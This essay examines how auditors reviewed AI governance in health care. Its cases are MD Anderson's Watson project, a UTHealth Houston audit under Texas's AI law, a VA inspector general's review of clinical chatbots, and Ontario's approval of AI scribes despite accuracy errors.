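In its annual report, the University of Texas System summarized these findings in one sentence, writing that MD Anderson's standard procedures were sufficient but staff had not applied them consistently to this project. In an auditor's terms, the controls were well designed but did not operate consistently. The report lists the review twice, once among the year's risk-based audits and once under consulting and non-audit services. Under the IIA's definitions, consulting work gives the board no assurance, so it is unclear whether this review, which newspapers called an audit, was meant to give any.

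### No opinion on whether it worked

The reviewers examined contracting, purchasing and compliance, but not project management or system development. CIO quotes their warning not to treat the work as "an opinion on the scientific basis or functional capabilities of the system". An outside consultant was reviewing those questions separately.

IBM used the warning to defend Watson. Its official response, reproduced in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, described the review as an assessment of procurement, not of the system's value. It added that, according to the review, Watson had reached 90% accuracy in lung cancer decision support. A few months later, an IBM executive repeated to the trade publication BioWorld that the review "was not an assessment of the technology". Chin went further in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*,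 calling the system "a success technically".

Other facts in the review point the other way. MD Anderson's agreement with IBM described the system as not ready for clinical use and prohibited using it to treat patients except for testing. The hospital had run its pilots with ClinicStation, its old medical records system, then switched to Epic in 2016, and nobody had adapted the Advisor to read Epic records.

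These statements can all be true. A program that gives good advice from ClinicStation records may be a technical success and still be useless to a hospital whose records are in Epic. The 90% figure does little to settle the matter unless the reader knows who judged the answers, which patients they concerned and how serious the errors in the other 10% were. The reviewers recorded the figure without testing it, and had said that they would not test it.

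So the board could learn from the review that staff had broken purchasing rules, but not whether the software gave good advice. Dividing the work this way was fair if the board also received the consultant's work. With only the purchasing review, the board could easily have concluded either that Watson had failed or that its only problem was paperwork.

### Was it research or IT?

The reviewers also found that the project had skipped MD Anderson's approval process for information technology. Chin disagreed that the process applied, because she saw the project as donor-funded research that was too risky for ordinary grants. "It's an experiment," she told Xconomy. She added that the hospital's chief information officer and two other IT leaders had attended the weekly meetings and could have objected.

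MD Anderson's written definition, quoted in The Cancer Letter's *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (2017), described an IT project as an initiative that provides technology solutions, has well-defined parameters, specific objectives, a completion date and a set budget, and takes more than 80 hours of work. The reviewers thought the Advisor qualified. It had contracts, vendors, deliverables and a version 1.0 aimed at a named group of patients, and it must have taken more than 80 hours.

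Chin's reading has some basis, since a project that adds lung cancer two years after starting on leukaemia does not have well-defined parameters. But if the Advisor was research, one would expect research controls to replace the IT ones. Outside grant review would have been one such control, and by her own account the project never went through it. The project therefore had neither kind of review. IT leaders attended a weekly meeting, but this was no substitute, because they were there to give support, which is a different job from that of a committee that can refuse money.

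The shifting goals also left the reviewers with no standard for judging the vendors' work. They reported that the hospital had paid invoices whether or not the vendors had delivered the services in the contract. Chin called this inaccurate, saying that staff had reviewed the deliverables and the vendors had met them, though the deliverables were no longer identical to those in the contract 18 months earlier. William McRaven, the UT System's chancellor, accepted that research goals change, but wrote that the "incomplete documentary record" made it impossible to determine whether the vendors had met the revised milestones. Nobody had written down the new goals when the old ones lapsed, so neither side could prove its case.

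Hospitals can easily repeat this. A researcher can build a prediction model with grant money and lend it to a ward without going through purchasing or IT approval. An auditor who starts from the list of purchases won't find that model.

### What Texas law now requires

By 2026 the UT System's auditors had more specific criteria. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since 1 September 2025, regulates how state agencies and local governments use AI. Each agency must report an inventory of its AI systems, with an evaluation of each system's purpose and the measures that reduce its risks. It must also adopt a code of ethics and minimum standards written by the state's Department of Information Resources. The news outlet GovTech reported that the department's board adopted those rules in February 2026.

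The strictest duties apply only to a "heightened scrutiny" system. The definition has several steps.

- The system must be specifically intended to make a consequential decision autonomously, or to be a controlling factor in one.
- A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to a government service, or on the conditions of that access.
- A controlling factor is either the principal basis for the decision, meaning that no human gave the output meaningful consideration, or something capable of altering the outcome.
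- The category leaves out systems intended for narrow procedural tasks, for improving work a human has already finished, for preparing an assessment, or for detecting patterns in past decisions.

On a plain reading, an AI scribe falls outside the category because drafting a note is a procedural or preparatory task. Careful people could disagree about a sepsis model or an essay detector. A sepsis alert can change what a doctor does, but a hospital could argue that the score only prepares the doctor's own assessment, or that the choice of treatment is unrelated to access to a government service. An essay detector that leads a state university to suspend a student seems more likely to fall inside the category, unless the university uses its output only to prepare for a hearing.

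An agency must assess and document a heightened-scrutiny system's known security risks, performance metrics and transparency measures before deploying it, and again after any material change to the system, its data or its intended use. Apart from a trial programme for new products, this is the statute's only requirement to record how well a particular system works. The statute sets no minimum performance level and does not require a hospital to measure performance on its own patients, so a hospital could arguably comply by filing the vendor's numbers.

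The agency or its vendor must also carry out an impact assessment of every such system. This covers the system's limitations, how it handles information, and the risk of "unlawful harm", which the Texas Legislature defines as harm to members of legally protected groups through a consequential decision that violates the law. The assessment is mainly a check for illegal discrimination, so a sepsis model that misses cases equally in every group could pass.

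The public cannot obtain impact assessments under the state's open-records law. Public hospitals may also use one general sentence in a consent form to tell patients that treatment may involve AI. Patients therefore have little chance of checking anything themselves, so internal auditors, who can ask for the documents, are more important.

EdTX's *Texas K-12 AI Compliance Guide* (2026), written for school districts, lists two further controls from the department's rules, an AI risk officer who certifies all risk assessments and a procedure for immediately disabling any AI system. GovTech reported that the proposed code of ethics would also require agencies to put every AI system under human oversight and review.

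### UTHealth Houston's six objectives

*Artificial Intelligence Governance*, issued by UTHealth Houston on 9 June 2026, reports on an audit requested by the audit committee of that university, a health sciences institution in the UT System. The auditors, who held the usual accounting and IT audit certificates, sought to determine whether governance of AI deployment was adequate. They examined the university's list of AI systems as of 28 February 2026, and its software purchases and AI assessments from January and February of that year.

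They divided the task into six objectives. The middle column of the table below shows which of the four questions each objective addresses: whether there is a rule (1), whether people followed it (2), whether the control catches errors (3) and whether the system performs acceptably (4).

| What the auditors set out to determine | Question | Published result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the AI governance subcommittee meets on an ongoing basis | 2 | Nothing on its meetings, but it no longer approves AI systems |
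| Whether the standard vendor contract forbids vendors to train AI models on the data | 1 | No problem reported |
| Whether staff consider AI use and the heightened-scrutiny criteria when buying software | 2 | No assessment for 7 of 15 purchases |
| Whether assessments of AI vendors' systems are reasonable and complete | 2, and possibly 3 | No problem reported |
| Whether staff complete, monitor and document impact assessments for heightened-scrutiny systems | 2 | No problem reported |
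| Whether Information Security's standard vendor assessment includes questions about AI risk and impact | 1 | No problem reported |

None of the six addresses question 4. An auditor could meet every objective without learning how often any AI system at UTHealth is wrong.

Some of the objectives are also narrower than they look. The contract objective covers the standard contract, but a large vendor may insist on its own terms, so an auditor would have to read the signed contracts to find out whether UTHealth's data is protected. The objective on vendor assessments could have led to the most thorough testing, because judging whether an assessment is reasonable means looking at its content. An auditor might redo one from scratch and see whether it raises a problem that the original missed. The published report states the objective but doesn't describe the test.

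The report lists problems and omits what went well, which is normal in internal audit and saves the committee's time. As a result, it shows no evidence for four of the six objectives. The auditors' working papers may contain plenty, but a reader of the report cannot tell whether the auditors tested those objectives thoroughly and found no problems, or only had a brief conversation about them.

The auditors' list of risks helps explain the choice of objectives. The list has three AI risks: that relying on AI will raise costs by requiring more controls and staff, that poor vetting will lead to a breach, and that AI will spread faster than anyone can monitor it, leading to data breaches and higher costs. It does not include the risk that a wrong output injures a patient. An audit plan based on costs and breaches will focus on contracts and security questionnaires.

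### Seven purchases nobody had classified

The most serious finding concerned software purchases above $100,000. The auditors reviewed 14 renewals and one new purchase. Information Security had not assessed whether six of the renewals and the new purchase belonged in the heightened-scrutiny category. The auditors rated this finding "high", which on their scale means a medium to high probability of adverse effects on a significant office or process, or on the whole university.

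Seven of the 15 purchases had no assessment. The sample is small, but if it were drawn at random from many purchases, the true share without an assessment would probably be between 25% and 70%. Even at 25%, the control would be failing regularly.

The effect of the failure is less clear, because UTHealth Houston does not state how many of the seven products contain AI. All seven may be ordinary databases, in which case the missing assessments did no harm, or one may be an AI triage tool. The finding is essentially that nobody could tell without doing the assessments.

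The criterion is also slightly off. The auditors cite a university policy that requires Information Security to review each AI system submitted to the inventory, but the seven purchases may never have been submitted. Managers told the auditors that each system's owner has to request the assessment, so Information Security may have complied with the policy as written by reviewing everything it received. The weakness would then be in the control's design, which depends on a busy department head remembering to request an assessment. Under "Cause," the report only repeats that staff do not assess purchases consistently and does not mention this possible design weakness.

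Management's first remedy addresses the design by adding a question to every request in the university's purchasing system, asking whether the software uses AI. The question was to be added by 15 June 2026, and a "yes" would alert Information Security. This is much better than relying on memory, but it still depends on the person filling in the form, who may not know that the vendor recently added an AI feature to an old product. That is most likely to happen with renewals, which made up most of the purchases. By 15 July, Information Security was also to have a checklist, based on the statute, for deciding which systems count as heightened-scrutiny systems.

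A follow-up audit could go beyond confirming that these controls exist and test whether they work. The auditors could take 20 requests on which the buyer answered "no" and check the vendors' documentation for AI features. They could also have a second qualified person apply the checklist to 20 classified systems without seeing the first answers, then count the disagreements. That would address question 3 for the classification control without requiring data scientists.

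The missing classifications also weaken the auditors' finding of no problem with impact assessments for heightened-scrutiny systems. If staff left nearly half of the sampled purchases unclassified, the list of such systems may be incomplete, and assessments for the listed systems would not show that all heightened-scrutiny systems had been assessed. The list may even have been empty, as the report does not include the number of systems on it.

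### The committee that stopped approving

University policy also required the AI Governance Committee to approve every AI system, but managers told the auditors that the committee no longer did so. The auditors rated this "medium", identified the risk as noncompliance with policy, and recommended updating the policy to match current practice. Management agreed to update it by 15 January 2027.

There is a sensible case for this advice. The university wrote the policy before Texas passed its AI law, and a committee that votes on every tool at a large institution may delay decisions or approve tools without real review. If Information Security now does the screening under the state's rules, keeping an obsolete approval step only confuses people. Staff who openly ignore one policy also learn to ignore others.

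The advice is sound only if something has replaced the committee's approval, and the report does not identify a replacement. The obvious candidate is Information Security's assessment, but the auditors found that this assessment was missing for 7 of 15 purchases. A security office may also be the wrong body for the decision, because it can judge whether a vendor encrypts patient records but is not well placed to judge whether a tool gives good medical advice.

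The auditors relied here on what managers told them. They could also have asked when the committee's approvals stopped, then used the inventory to count the systems that had gone live since without its approval. Asking who had approved those systems in the committee's place would have taken about an afternoon, and the answers would have shown whether the committee's work had moved elsewhere or ended.

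The audit reported no problems on its first objective, whether the committee meets, so the committee may well have met on schedule throughout the period when it approved nothing.

### What "adequate" means here

The auditors' overall conclusion was that governance around AI deployment is adequate. They noted the two findings as opportunities for improvement.

Several facts support that verdict. Four objectives produced no reported problems, neither finding received the top rating of "priority", and management accepted both and set dates to address them. The department had also adopted the state's rules only during the two months under review, so few institutions would have had every step in place.

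Still, the two findings concern the two points where someone could have stopped an unsuitable AI system. Staff often skipped the classification, and the committee had given up its approval role. Another auditor could conclude "needs improvement" from the same facts. The report defines its ratings for individual findings but not the word "adequate", so readers cannot check how a gap rated high in a main control fits the overall verdict.

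The report describes effective governance as ensuring that AI systems are "transparent, accountable, fair, and secure", a list that omits accuracy. The auditors did not test whether the university's AI tools work or claim that they do, but a committee member could take "adequate" to mean that they do. The Watson reviewers included a sentence to prevent that kind of misreading, and a similar one would have been useful here.

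### Checking the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, criticised this style of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about how audits spread through British public life. He argued that auditors lack the resources to inspect all of an organisation's work, so they inspect the system by which the organisation controls its work. Power called this the control of control. Auditors need records of that system to examine, so organisations learn to produce them. In some places a few specialists handle the paperwork while everyone else carries on as before, which Power called decoupling. Elsewhere people change the work itself to suit whatever is easy to document. In both cases, in Power's account, the board takes reassurance from a clean audit but learns little from it about the quality of the work. When something goes wrong, the usual response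 is to demand more audits.

UTHealth's second finding fits this description well. Practice did not match policy, and the auditors recommended changing the policy. Once management has done so, the next audit can find full compliance, although no AI system will have become safer or more accurate. The Watson review also fits. Approvals leave documents, so the reviewers could establish that eight of ten invoices lacked proper evidence of approval. The quality of the advice would have left no such record, and the reviewers did not assess it.

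An auditor can reasonably reply that a performance test covers only a system somebody has decided to test, and the same two cases support this. Nobody could have tested the seven unassessed purchases for accuracy, since nobody had established whether they contained AI. Only a person going through purchasing records would have found them. At MD Anderson, a test of the Advisor on lung cancer cases might have produced a figure near 90% and satisfied a committee. It would have missed the uncompetitive contracts, the undocumented payments and quite possibly the system's inability to read the hospital's new records, which was reported by reviewers who were there to look at contracts. Their work also had consequences. CIO, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributed DePinho's resignation as president to the fallout from the project.

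Reading 15 purchase files also takes a few days' work, far less than measuring the error rate of a single clinical tool.

The reply shows that hospitals and universities need governance audits, but it does not answer Power's complaint about the comfort boards take from them. To justify that comfort, auditors would need evidence that systems that pass through good governance tend to work well, and neither Texas audit contains any. Such systems plausibly do, since a committee that asks for error rates will sometimes reject a bad product. But a committee that asks only about contracts and encryption could plausibly approve bad and good products alike.

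The two positions are closer in practice than in principle, because a governance audit can include a small amount of testing of the AI systems themselves. UTHealth's auditors had the inventory of AI systems. They could have picked three that doctors use and asked each owner for the most recent error rate, the cases behind it and the date of the measurement. They could have reported a missing error rate as a finding without any statistical work, and re-performed the measurement on a few dozen cases, with a clinician's help, where an owner did have one.

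## The inspector general's review of chatbots in US veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 medical centres and more than 1,000 outpatient sites for over 9 million enrolled veterans. Its clinicians may use two general-purpose chatbots with patients' health information. In June 2026 VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published a review of that use. The review team had more legal power than the Texas auditors and included clinicians, but it didn't test what the chatbots wrote either.

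### How an inspector general differs from an internal auditor

An inspector general heads an office that audits and investigates a government department from inside it, without answering to its ordinary managers. Under the federal statute, as reprinted in FedLexGraph's *Inspectors General*, the president appoints each inspector general with the Senate's consent, and the inspector general must keep both Congress and the head of the department informed of problems. An older text of the law, on the website of the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG), bars even the head of the department from stopping an audit or a subpoena. The official code on govinfo, the government's publications site, adds a right of timely access to the department's records. The president can remove an inspector general but must give Congress the reasons.

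Internal auditors have only the access and protection that their board grants them, which could matter a lot with AI vendors. If a scribe company refuses to hand over its error rates, a hospital's internal auditors can only rely on the contract, whereas an inspector general can subpoena the data. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Offices of Inspector General* describes this power.

VA has an inspector general, and its hospital system also has its own internal audit unit. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed that unit in *Additional Actions Needed to Improve Oversight of Health Care System* (2024). The unit had 15 staff and had completed 13 reports between 2016 and 2023. In July 2024 the post of chief audit executive was vacant, and the acting head was the chief compliance officer, whose own programmes the unit might have to audit. No law requires the hospital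 system to have an internal audit unit.

The inspector general's office has more than 900 professional staff, according to VA OIG's *About the OIG*, and a 1988 law specifically charges it with overseeing veterans' medical care. The four-person team on the chatbot review included a physician, a psychologist, a social worker and a lawyer.

GAO also reported that VA's hospital system had dropped the three lines model in fiscal year 2024 because it found the model too unclear for such a complex organisation. The hospital system replaced the model with its own scheme of overlapping levels of oversight, but nobody responsible for patient safety was monitoring the chatbots.

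The inspectors followed federal standards for inspections, so they made findings and recommendations but gave no overall opinion like UTHealth's "adequate".

### What clinicians did with the chatbots

VA built one of the chatbots, VA GPT, and Microsoft supplies the other, Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical information, such as the transcript of a visit, with an instruction, called a prompt. The chatbot writes a draft that the clinician can copy into the patient's record. During the review, neither chatbot could search the web, so their medical knowledge was out of date. VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat.

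The inspectors could not find out how many clinicians worked this way, because VA had no way to measure it. The closest figures in the final report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), were for two staff discussion sites about AI, which had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days. Some news outlets reported more than 15,000 chatbot users, apparently by adding the two numbers, as Bureaucracy Times' blog post *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) pointed out. That total may count some people twice, and it may include people who read the discussions but don't use a chatbot to draft notes.

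Better evidence came from an app that two staff members had made for sharing prompts. It held 135 prompts, and the inspectors classed 79 as clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and 6 for other purposes. The prompts show that clinicians were writing notes with the chatbots, and VA could have known this because the app was on one of its own sites. Staff chose what to upload, so the counts don't show what share of all chatbot use is clinical.

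VA did not check the shared prompts or what they produced. If a prompt's author asked the chatbot to leave out "irrelevant history", and the chatbot sometimes treats an old drug reaction as irrelevant, everyone who copies the prompt gets the same fault.

### Why the scribe had safeguards and the chatbots had none

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to identify "high-impact" uses of AI, which need a minimum set of safeguards. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on health and safety, among other things. VA gave this label to its Ambient AI Scribe but not to the chatbots, although most of the clinical prompts in the app served a similar purpose to the scribe.

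The scribe began as a pilot at ten facilities, and by mid-2026 about 4,000 staff were using it, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*. Some details of its monitoring come only from a sponsored article, Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026). In it, an executive at Abridge, which supplies the scribe, describes how clinicians give feedback and says that a national VA team audits a sample of notes.

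| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-impact label | Yes | No |
| Testing before use | Required | Not required |
| Training | Required, with an assessment | General training and optional tips |
| Feedback on bad drafts | Clinicians can flag a note (vendor's account) | No formal route |
| Checks on quality | A VA team audits a sample (vendor's account) | None of prompts or outputs |
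| Measure of use | About 400,000 recorded visits by late June 2026 (vendor's account) | None for clinical use |

The table compares only rules and procedures, so the chatbots' notes may be as accurate as the scribe's. The inspectors listed the scribe's safeguards without testing whether they worked, and the sponsored article gives no error rate. VA was satisfied enough to seek a department-wide contract, as Robles (2026) reported in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*.

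VA leaders defended the chatbots' lighter treatment by comparing them to search engines and stressing each user's responsibility. VA OIG called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds links while a chatbot writes new text.

The VA had a better defence in the definition of high-impact AI, which depends on whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. After the first warning, a VA official said that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. On that view, a chatbot's draft note is never the principal basis for a decision about care. The inspectors had themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, as Graham (2026) also reported in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility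 audits*. They likewise argued that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions.

But clinicians also have the final say on the scribe's notes, so the same argument would exempt the scribe, which VA had classed as high-impact. The inspectors also used standardised, peer-reviewed prompts and checked the output against the source material, precautions that VA left optional for clinicians.

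VA labeled 215 of the 367 uses in its 2025 inventory high-impact, by Nextgov/FCW's count. VA put none in the category for uses it had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. If it had put the chatbots there, the inspectors would have had a recorded decision to examine.

One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The budget office had told agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, and slow approval has its own risks, such as doctors pasting patients' details into free public chatbots. But a doctor who corrects a wrong dose in one draft cannot know whether 40 colleagues corrected the same mistake that week, so someone at a higher level has to look for such patterns.

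### Incident reporting as a control

VA's patient safety centre would be the natural place for that job, because a VA directive makes it and the quality office responsible for overseeing patient safety programmes. But the three-person National AI Institute and the chief AI officer's team had introduced the chatbots without coordinating with the centre. The centre's lead on AI recalled one meeting with the digital health office, and the centre's other attempts to make contact did not lead to a joint working group.

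The centre learns about errors mainly from incident reports, as most hospitals do. Staff describe a mistake or near miss, and safety specialists look for patterns in the reports. For some events, a team carries out a root cause analysis, a structured inquiry into why the event happened. Incident reporting detects errors only after they occur, and only if staff notice and report them.

VA's reporting system, which it shares with the military's health agency, receives about 180,000 submissions a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

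The empty search is very weak evidence of how often the chatbots made mistakes. If a chatbot leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note and the doctor signs it without noticing, a pharmacist who discovers the problem months later will see an ordinary note with the doctor's name on it. The pharmacist will report a medication error, with no reason to think of AI. Even a safety manager who suspected a chatbot would have found no category for it on the form. "We don't have the best answer yet," the centre's AI lead told the inspectors.

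Such a system could miss hundreds of serious errors a year, so a search that finds nothing does not rule them out. VA OIG cited a study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical notes, in which 1.5% of sentences were fabricated and 44% of those fabrications were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. As a rough calculation, if VA clinicians drafted 1,000 notes a week, each 20 sentences long, the drafts would contain about 130 serious fabrications a week at those rates. If the clinicians caught 95% of them, more than 300 a year would still reach patients' records. The volume and the catch rate are invented, and the study did not test VA's chatbots.

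The centre had asked the military health agency in 2025 to add AI to the form's list of causes, but no formal decision followed. After the inspectors' first warning, VA planned an AI category and a campaign to teach staff to recognise and report such events. These steps would help the safety manager but not the pharmacist, who still can't tell which notes a chatbot drafted. VA can't identify those notes afterwards either, so it can't search old records for a fault it discovers later. A line in each note naming the tool that drafted it would fix this easily, provided that clinicians didn't delete it.

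Auditors could test such a reporting system without examining the AI. They could ask 100 clinicians, in confidence, whether they had found a serious error in a chatbot's draft in the past month, and compare the answers with the reports on file. If 12 had found one and nobody had filed a report, the control would be missing nearly all such errors.

### What the inspectors could establish

The review began on 14 October 2025 and stopped for more than three weeks during a government shutdown. The inspectors interviewed leaders of the AI, technology and patient safety offices and read policies, internal messages and minutes. On 15 January 2026, before finishing the review, they published a warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They had found that the hospital system had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI,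 and so no feedback loop for using errors to improve the tools.

Interviews are normally the weakest audit evidence, but they are better at proving that a control is missing than that one works. The officials who would have run a tracking process told the inspectors there was none, although saying so was not in their interest. A search of the incident system also found nothing, which is consistent with their account. Without a process, the inspectors had nothing to sample. Their finding did not depend on how often the chatbots made errors, so they could publish it within about three months, without waiting for a performance test.

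The inspectors could not establish how often the chatbots were wrong or whether any patient was harmed. VA OIG concluded that weak oversight "could lead to" serious and preventable errors, but the only error rates supporting that conclusion come from Asgari and colleagues.

The inspectors could have partly tested accuracy themselves. They had 56 note-drafting prompts that VA staff had written and shared. Running each one on five scripted visits would have produced 280 drafts, which a clinician could have checked in about 93 hours at 20 minutes each. This would have shown whether the shared prompts tend to omit allergies or invent doses, though not VA's overall error rate, because nobody knows which prompts clinicians actually use. VA OIG suggested testing prompts for errors but left the work to VA. Harm to patients would have been much harder to study, because the inspectors would have had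 to find the AI-drafted notes.

### Three recommendations, all due in April 2027

The final report came out on 11 June 2026 with three recommendations to the under secretary for health, who runs the hospital system:

1. Define which clinical uses of the chatbots are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards on tools such as the scribe should be adapted for the chatbots.
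3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to report AI-related events.

The under secretary, John Bartrum, agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. As worded, the second could be met by evaluating safeguards and adopting none. In his plan, Bartrum promised more, including performance assessments before deployment and continuing monitoring whenever staff use general-purpose AI tools in clinical work.

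The plan also includes penalties for inappropriate use of the tools, which could undermine the third recommendation. A nurse who found a dangerous error in a draft after using a chatbot in a forbidden way would have to admit breaking the rules to report it. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events in guidance that VA OIG itself cites. VA would do well to adopt such reporting before it announces any penalties.

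In July 2026 VA OIG listed all three recommendations as open, and in November Bureaucracy Times reported that the target date was still April 2027. That is 15 months after the first warning, and the review did not ask VA to restrict the chatbots in the meantime. Bartrum has since resigned, according to FedScoop's *VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure*, so a successor will have to carry out the plan. VA OIG says it will follow up to check that the changes are effective and lasting. A convincing follow-up on the chatbots would need a measured error rate as well as a copy of the new guidance.

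The US health department's inspector general has started a broader audit. HHS OIG's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) aims to determine whether the department has established governance for its AI tools in line with federal and departmental requirements. It lists transparency, fairness, accountability, security and privacy as principles but does not mention accuracy. The office announced the audit on 2 July 2026, and later that month its project page listed no report.

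## Ontario's approval of AI note-taking tools for doctors

Unlike the auditors in Texas and at VA, Ontario's auditors had some measurements of how often an AI system was wrong, because the province had tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors and had kept the evaluators' comments. The results appear in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published on 12 May 2026.

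The Auditor General, Shelley Spence, is an external auditor who reports to the provincial legislature. Her office examined AI across the whole government, including the scribes. It gave an opinion, with reasonable assurance, on the government's processes for adopting AI, but not on the scribes' accuracy.

### How a scribe got onto the list

Ontario's Ministry of Health started the scribe programme to reduce doctors' paperwork. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the competition in consultation with the ministry, the agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, a provincial medical association subsidiary that helps doctors with digital tools. The competition produced a "vendor of record" arrangement, a list of pre-qualified sellers. It took effect on 27 April 2025 and runs for three years, according to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*. Hospitals and clinics can choose whether to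 use the list.

In the first stage, vendors declared whether their product met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those that said it did moved on to a second stage, where evaluators scored them out of 530 points. A vendor needed 371 points to get onto the list. The audit covered the 20 vendors that Supply Ontario approved.

OntarioMD wrote on its *AI scribes* page for doctors that the listed products "have met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage".

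### What the scribes wrote

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a health professional and a patient. Each vendor ran them through its scribe and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

The Auditor General of Ontario went through the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved vendors:

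- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 9 invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned.
- 17 left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and 6 did so in both.

Every vendor made at least one of these kinds of error. Some notes also included "no masses found" although nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. This is arguably worse than an omission, because the next doctor may skip an examination that seems to have been done.

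These figures are shares of vendors, so they do not mean that scribes get 60% of prescriptions wrong. All 20 heard the same two conversations, and one indistinct drug name could account for all 12 drug errors. Some of the products may also use the same speech or language model, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Two conversations are far too few to estimate an error rate, and nobody asked doctors to write notes from the same recordings, so there is no human error rate for comparison.

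The test was also lenient because vendors produced the notes offline, with no evaluator watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but this did not rule out running the recording several times and sending the best result. If a scribe makes a serious error in half of its drafts, the chance that four drafts all contain one is only 1 in 16. The submitted notes still contained errors, so those errors are hard to dismiss as bad luck.

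The auditors read the clinicians' comments, sorted them into types of error and counted the vendors in each, but did not score any notes themselves. This is inspection, which is usually weaker than re-performance, but the evidence was good because the evaluators were medically trained and did not work for the vendors, and because the comments embarrassed the organisations that held them.

### How to fail on accuracy and pass

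Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, just under 4%. The vendor's presence in Ontario, which included ownership, local partnerships and the location of its headquarters, was worth 159.

| What the evaluators scored | Maximum | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
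| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | 20 | 7 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

No criterion had a minimum score. A vendor that scored zero on accuracy, bias and all three security criteria would lose 123 points (20 + 10 + 93). With full marks on everything else, it would score 407 and pass by 36 points.

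Few vendors get full marks on the other lines, so average scores make a more realistic example. Suppose a vendor scored zero on four lines (accuracy, bias, the threat and privacy assessments, and the SOC 2 report) and the average on the rest. Its total would be 377, which is 28 points lower than if it had scored the average on every line, and it would still be approved.

A company with no presence in Ontario could not earn the 159 points for local presence, so its highest possible score was 371, exactly the minimum for getting onto the list. Losing one point for accuracy would have kept it off, while an Ontario company could have lost all 20 accuracy points and still qualified.

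The Auditor General recommended giving security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight in future purchases and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario disagreed with giving them more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together weighted them appropriately. This argument has a little merit, since the 47 points for clinical format also covered whether vendors monitor and improve the accuracy of their notes. But the mandatory stage relied on vendors' own declarations.

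Supply Ontario did accept minimum scores, which matter more than the weights. With a pass mark of 70%, a vendor can score zero on any single criterion worth 30% or less and still pass, so even quadrupling the weight of accuracy would not have excluded a scribe that got every note wrong. However, the agency said in its response that the thresholds would ensure an emphasis on security and privacy controls, and did not mention accuracy.

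### The missing documents, and what they would have shown

Supply Ontario asked vendors for security documents, or for a timeline for providing them. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 submitted no security reports or certificates from an outside body. Five submitted neither a threat risk assessment, which identifies weaknesses in a system's security, nor a privacy impact assessment. All of them declared that they had the necessary documents. Supply Ontario also accepted vendors' word that they kept patients' data in Canada.

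The agency's public description is hard to reconcile with this. Supply Ontario states that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification", and lists SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and HITRUST r2, a security certification, as acceptable. A hospital that read only that page would reasonably assume someone had seen a certificate for every product.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a vendor's controls over its customers' data. The report always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period of months.

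ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certifying body checks that a company assesses its security risks, chooses controls to match and keeps reviewing them. ISO 42001, published in 2023, takes the same approach to AI. A certified company has policies for its AI systems, assesses their risks and their effects on people, makes named staff responsible for them and monitors the results.

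An AI scribe might write hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, when the doctor prescribed hydroxyzine for itching. If the vendor encrypts the note, backs it up, stores it in Canada and prevents tampering, neither an accounting firm testing the vendor's security nor an ISO 27001 certifier would find anything wrong. The error would not violate "integrity", which in information security means that nobody has improperly altered the data.

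ISO 42001 comes closer, because a certified company should have a process for testing its AI. But the certifier checks whether the company has this process and follows it. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and the vendor may have tested its scribe on visits unlike the hospital's. The processing integrity section of a SOC 2 report has a similar limit. The auditor tests the vendor's own controls over accuracy, such as a monthly quality check, and does not count the errors in a customer's notes.

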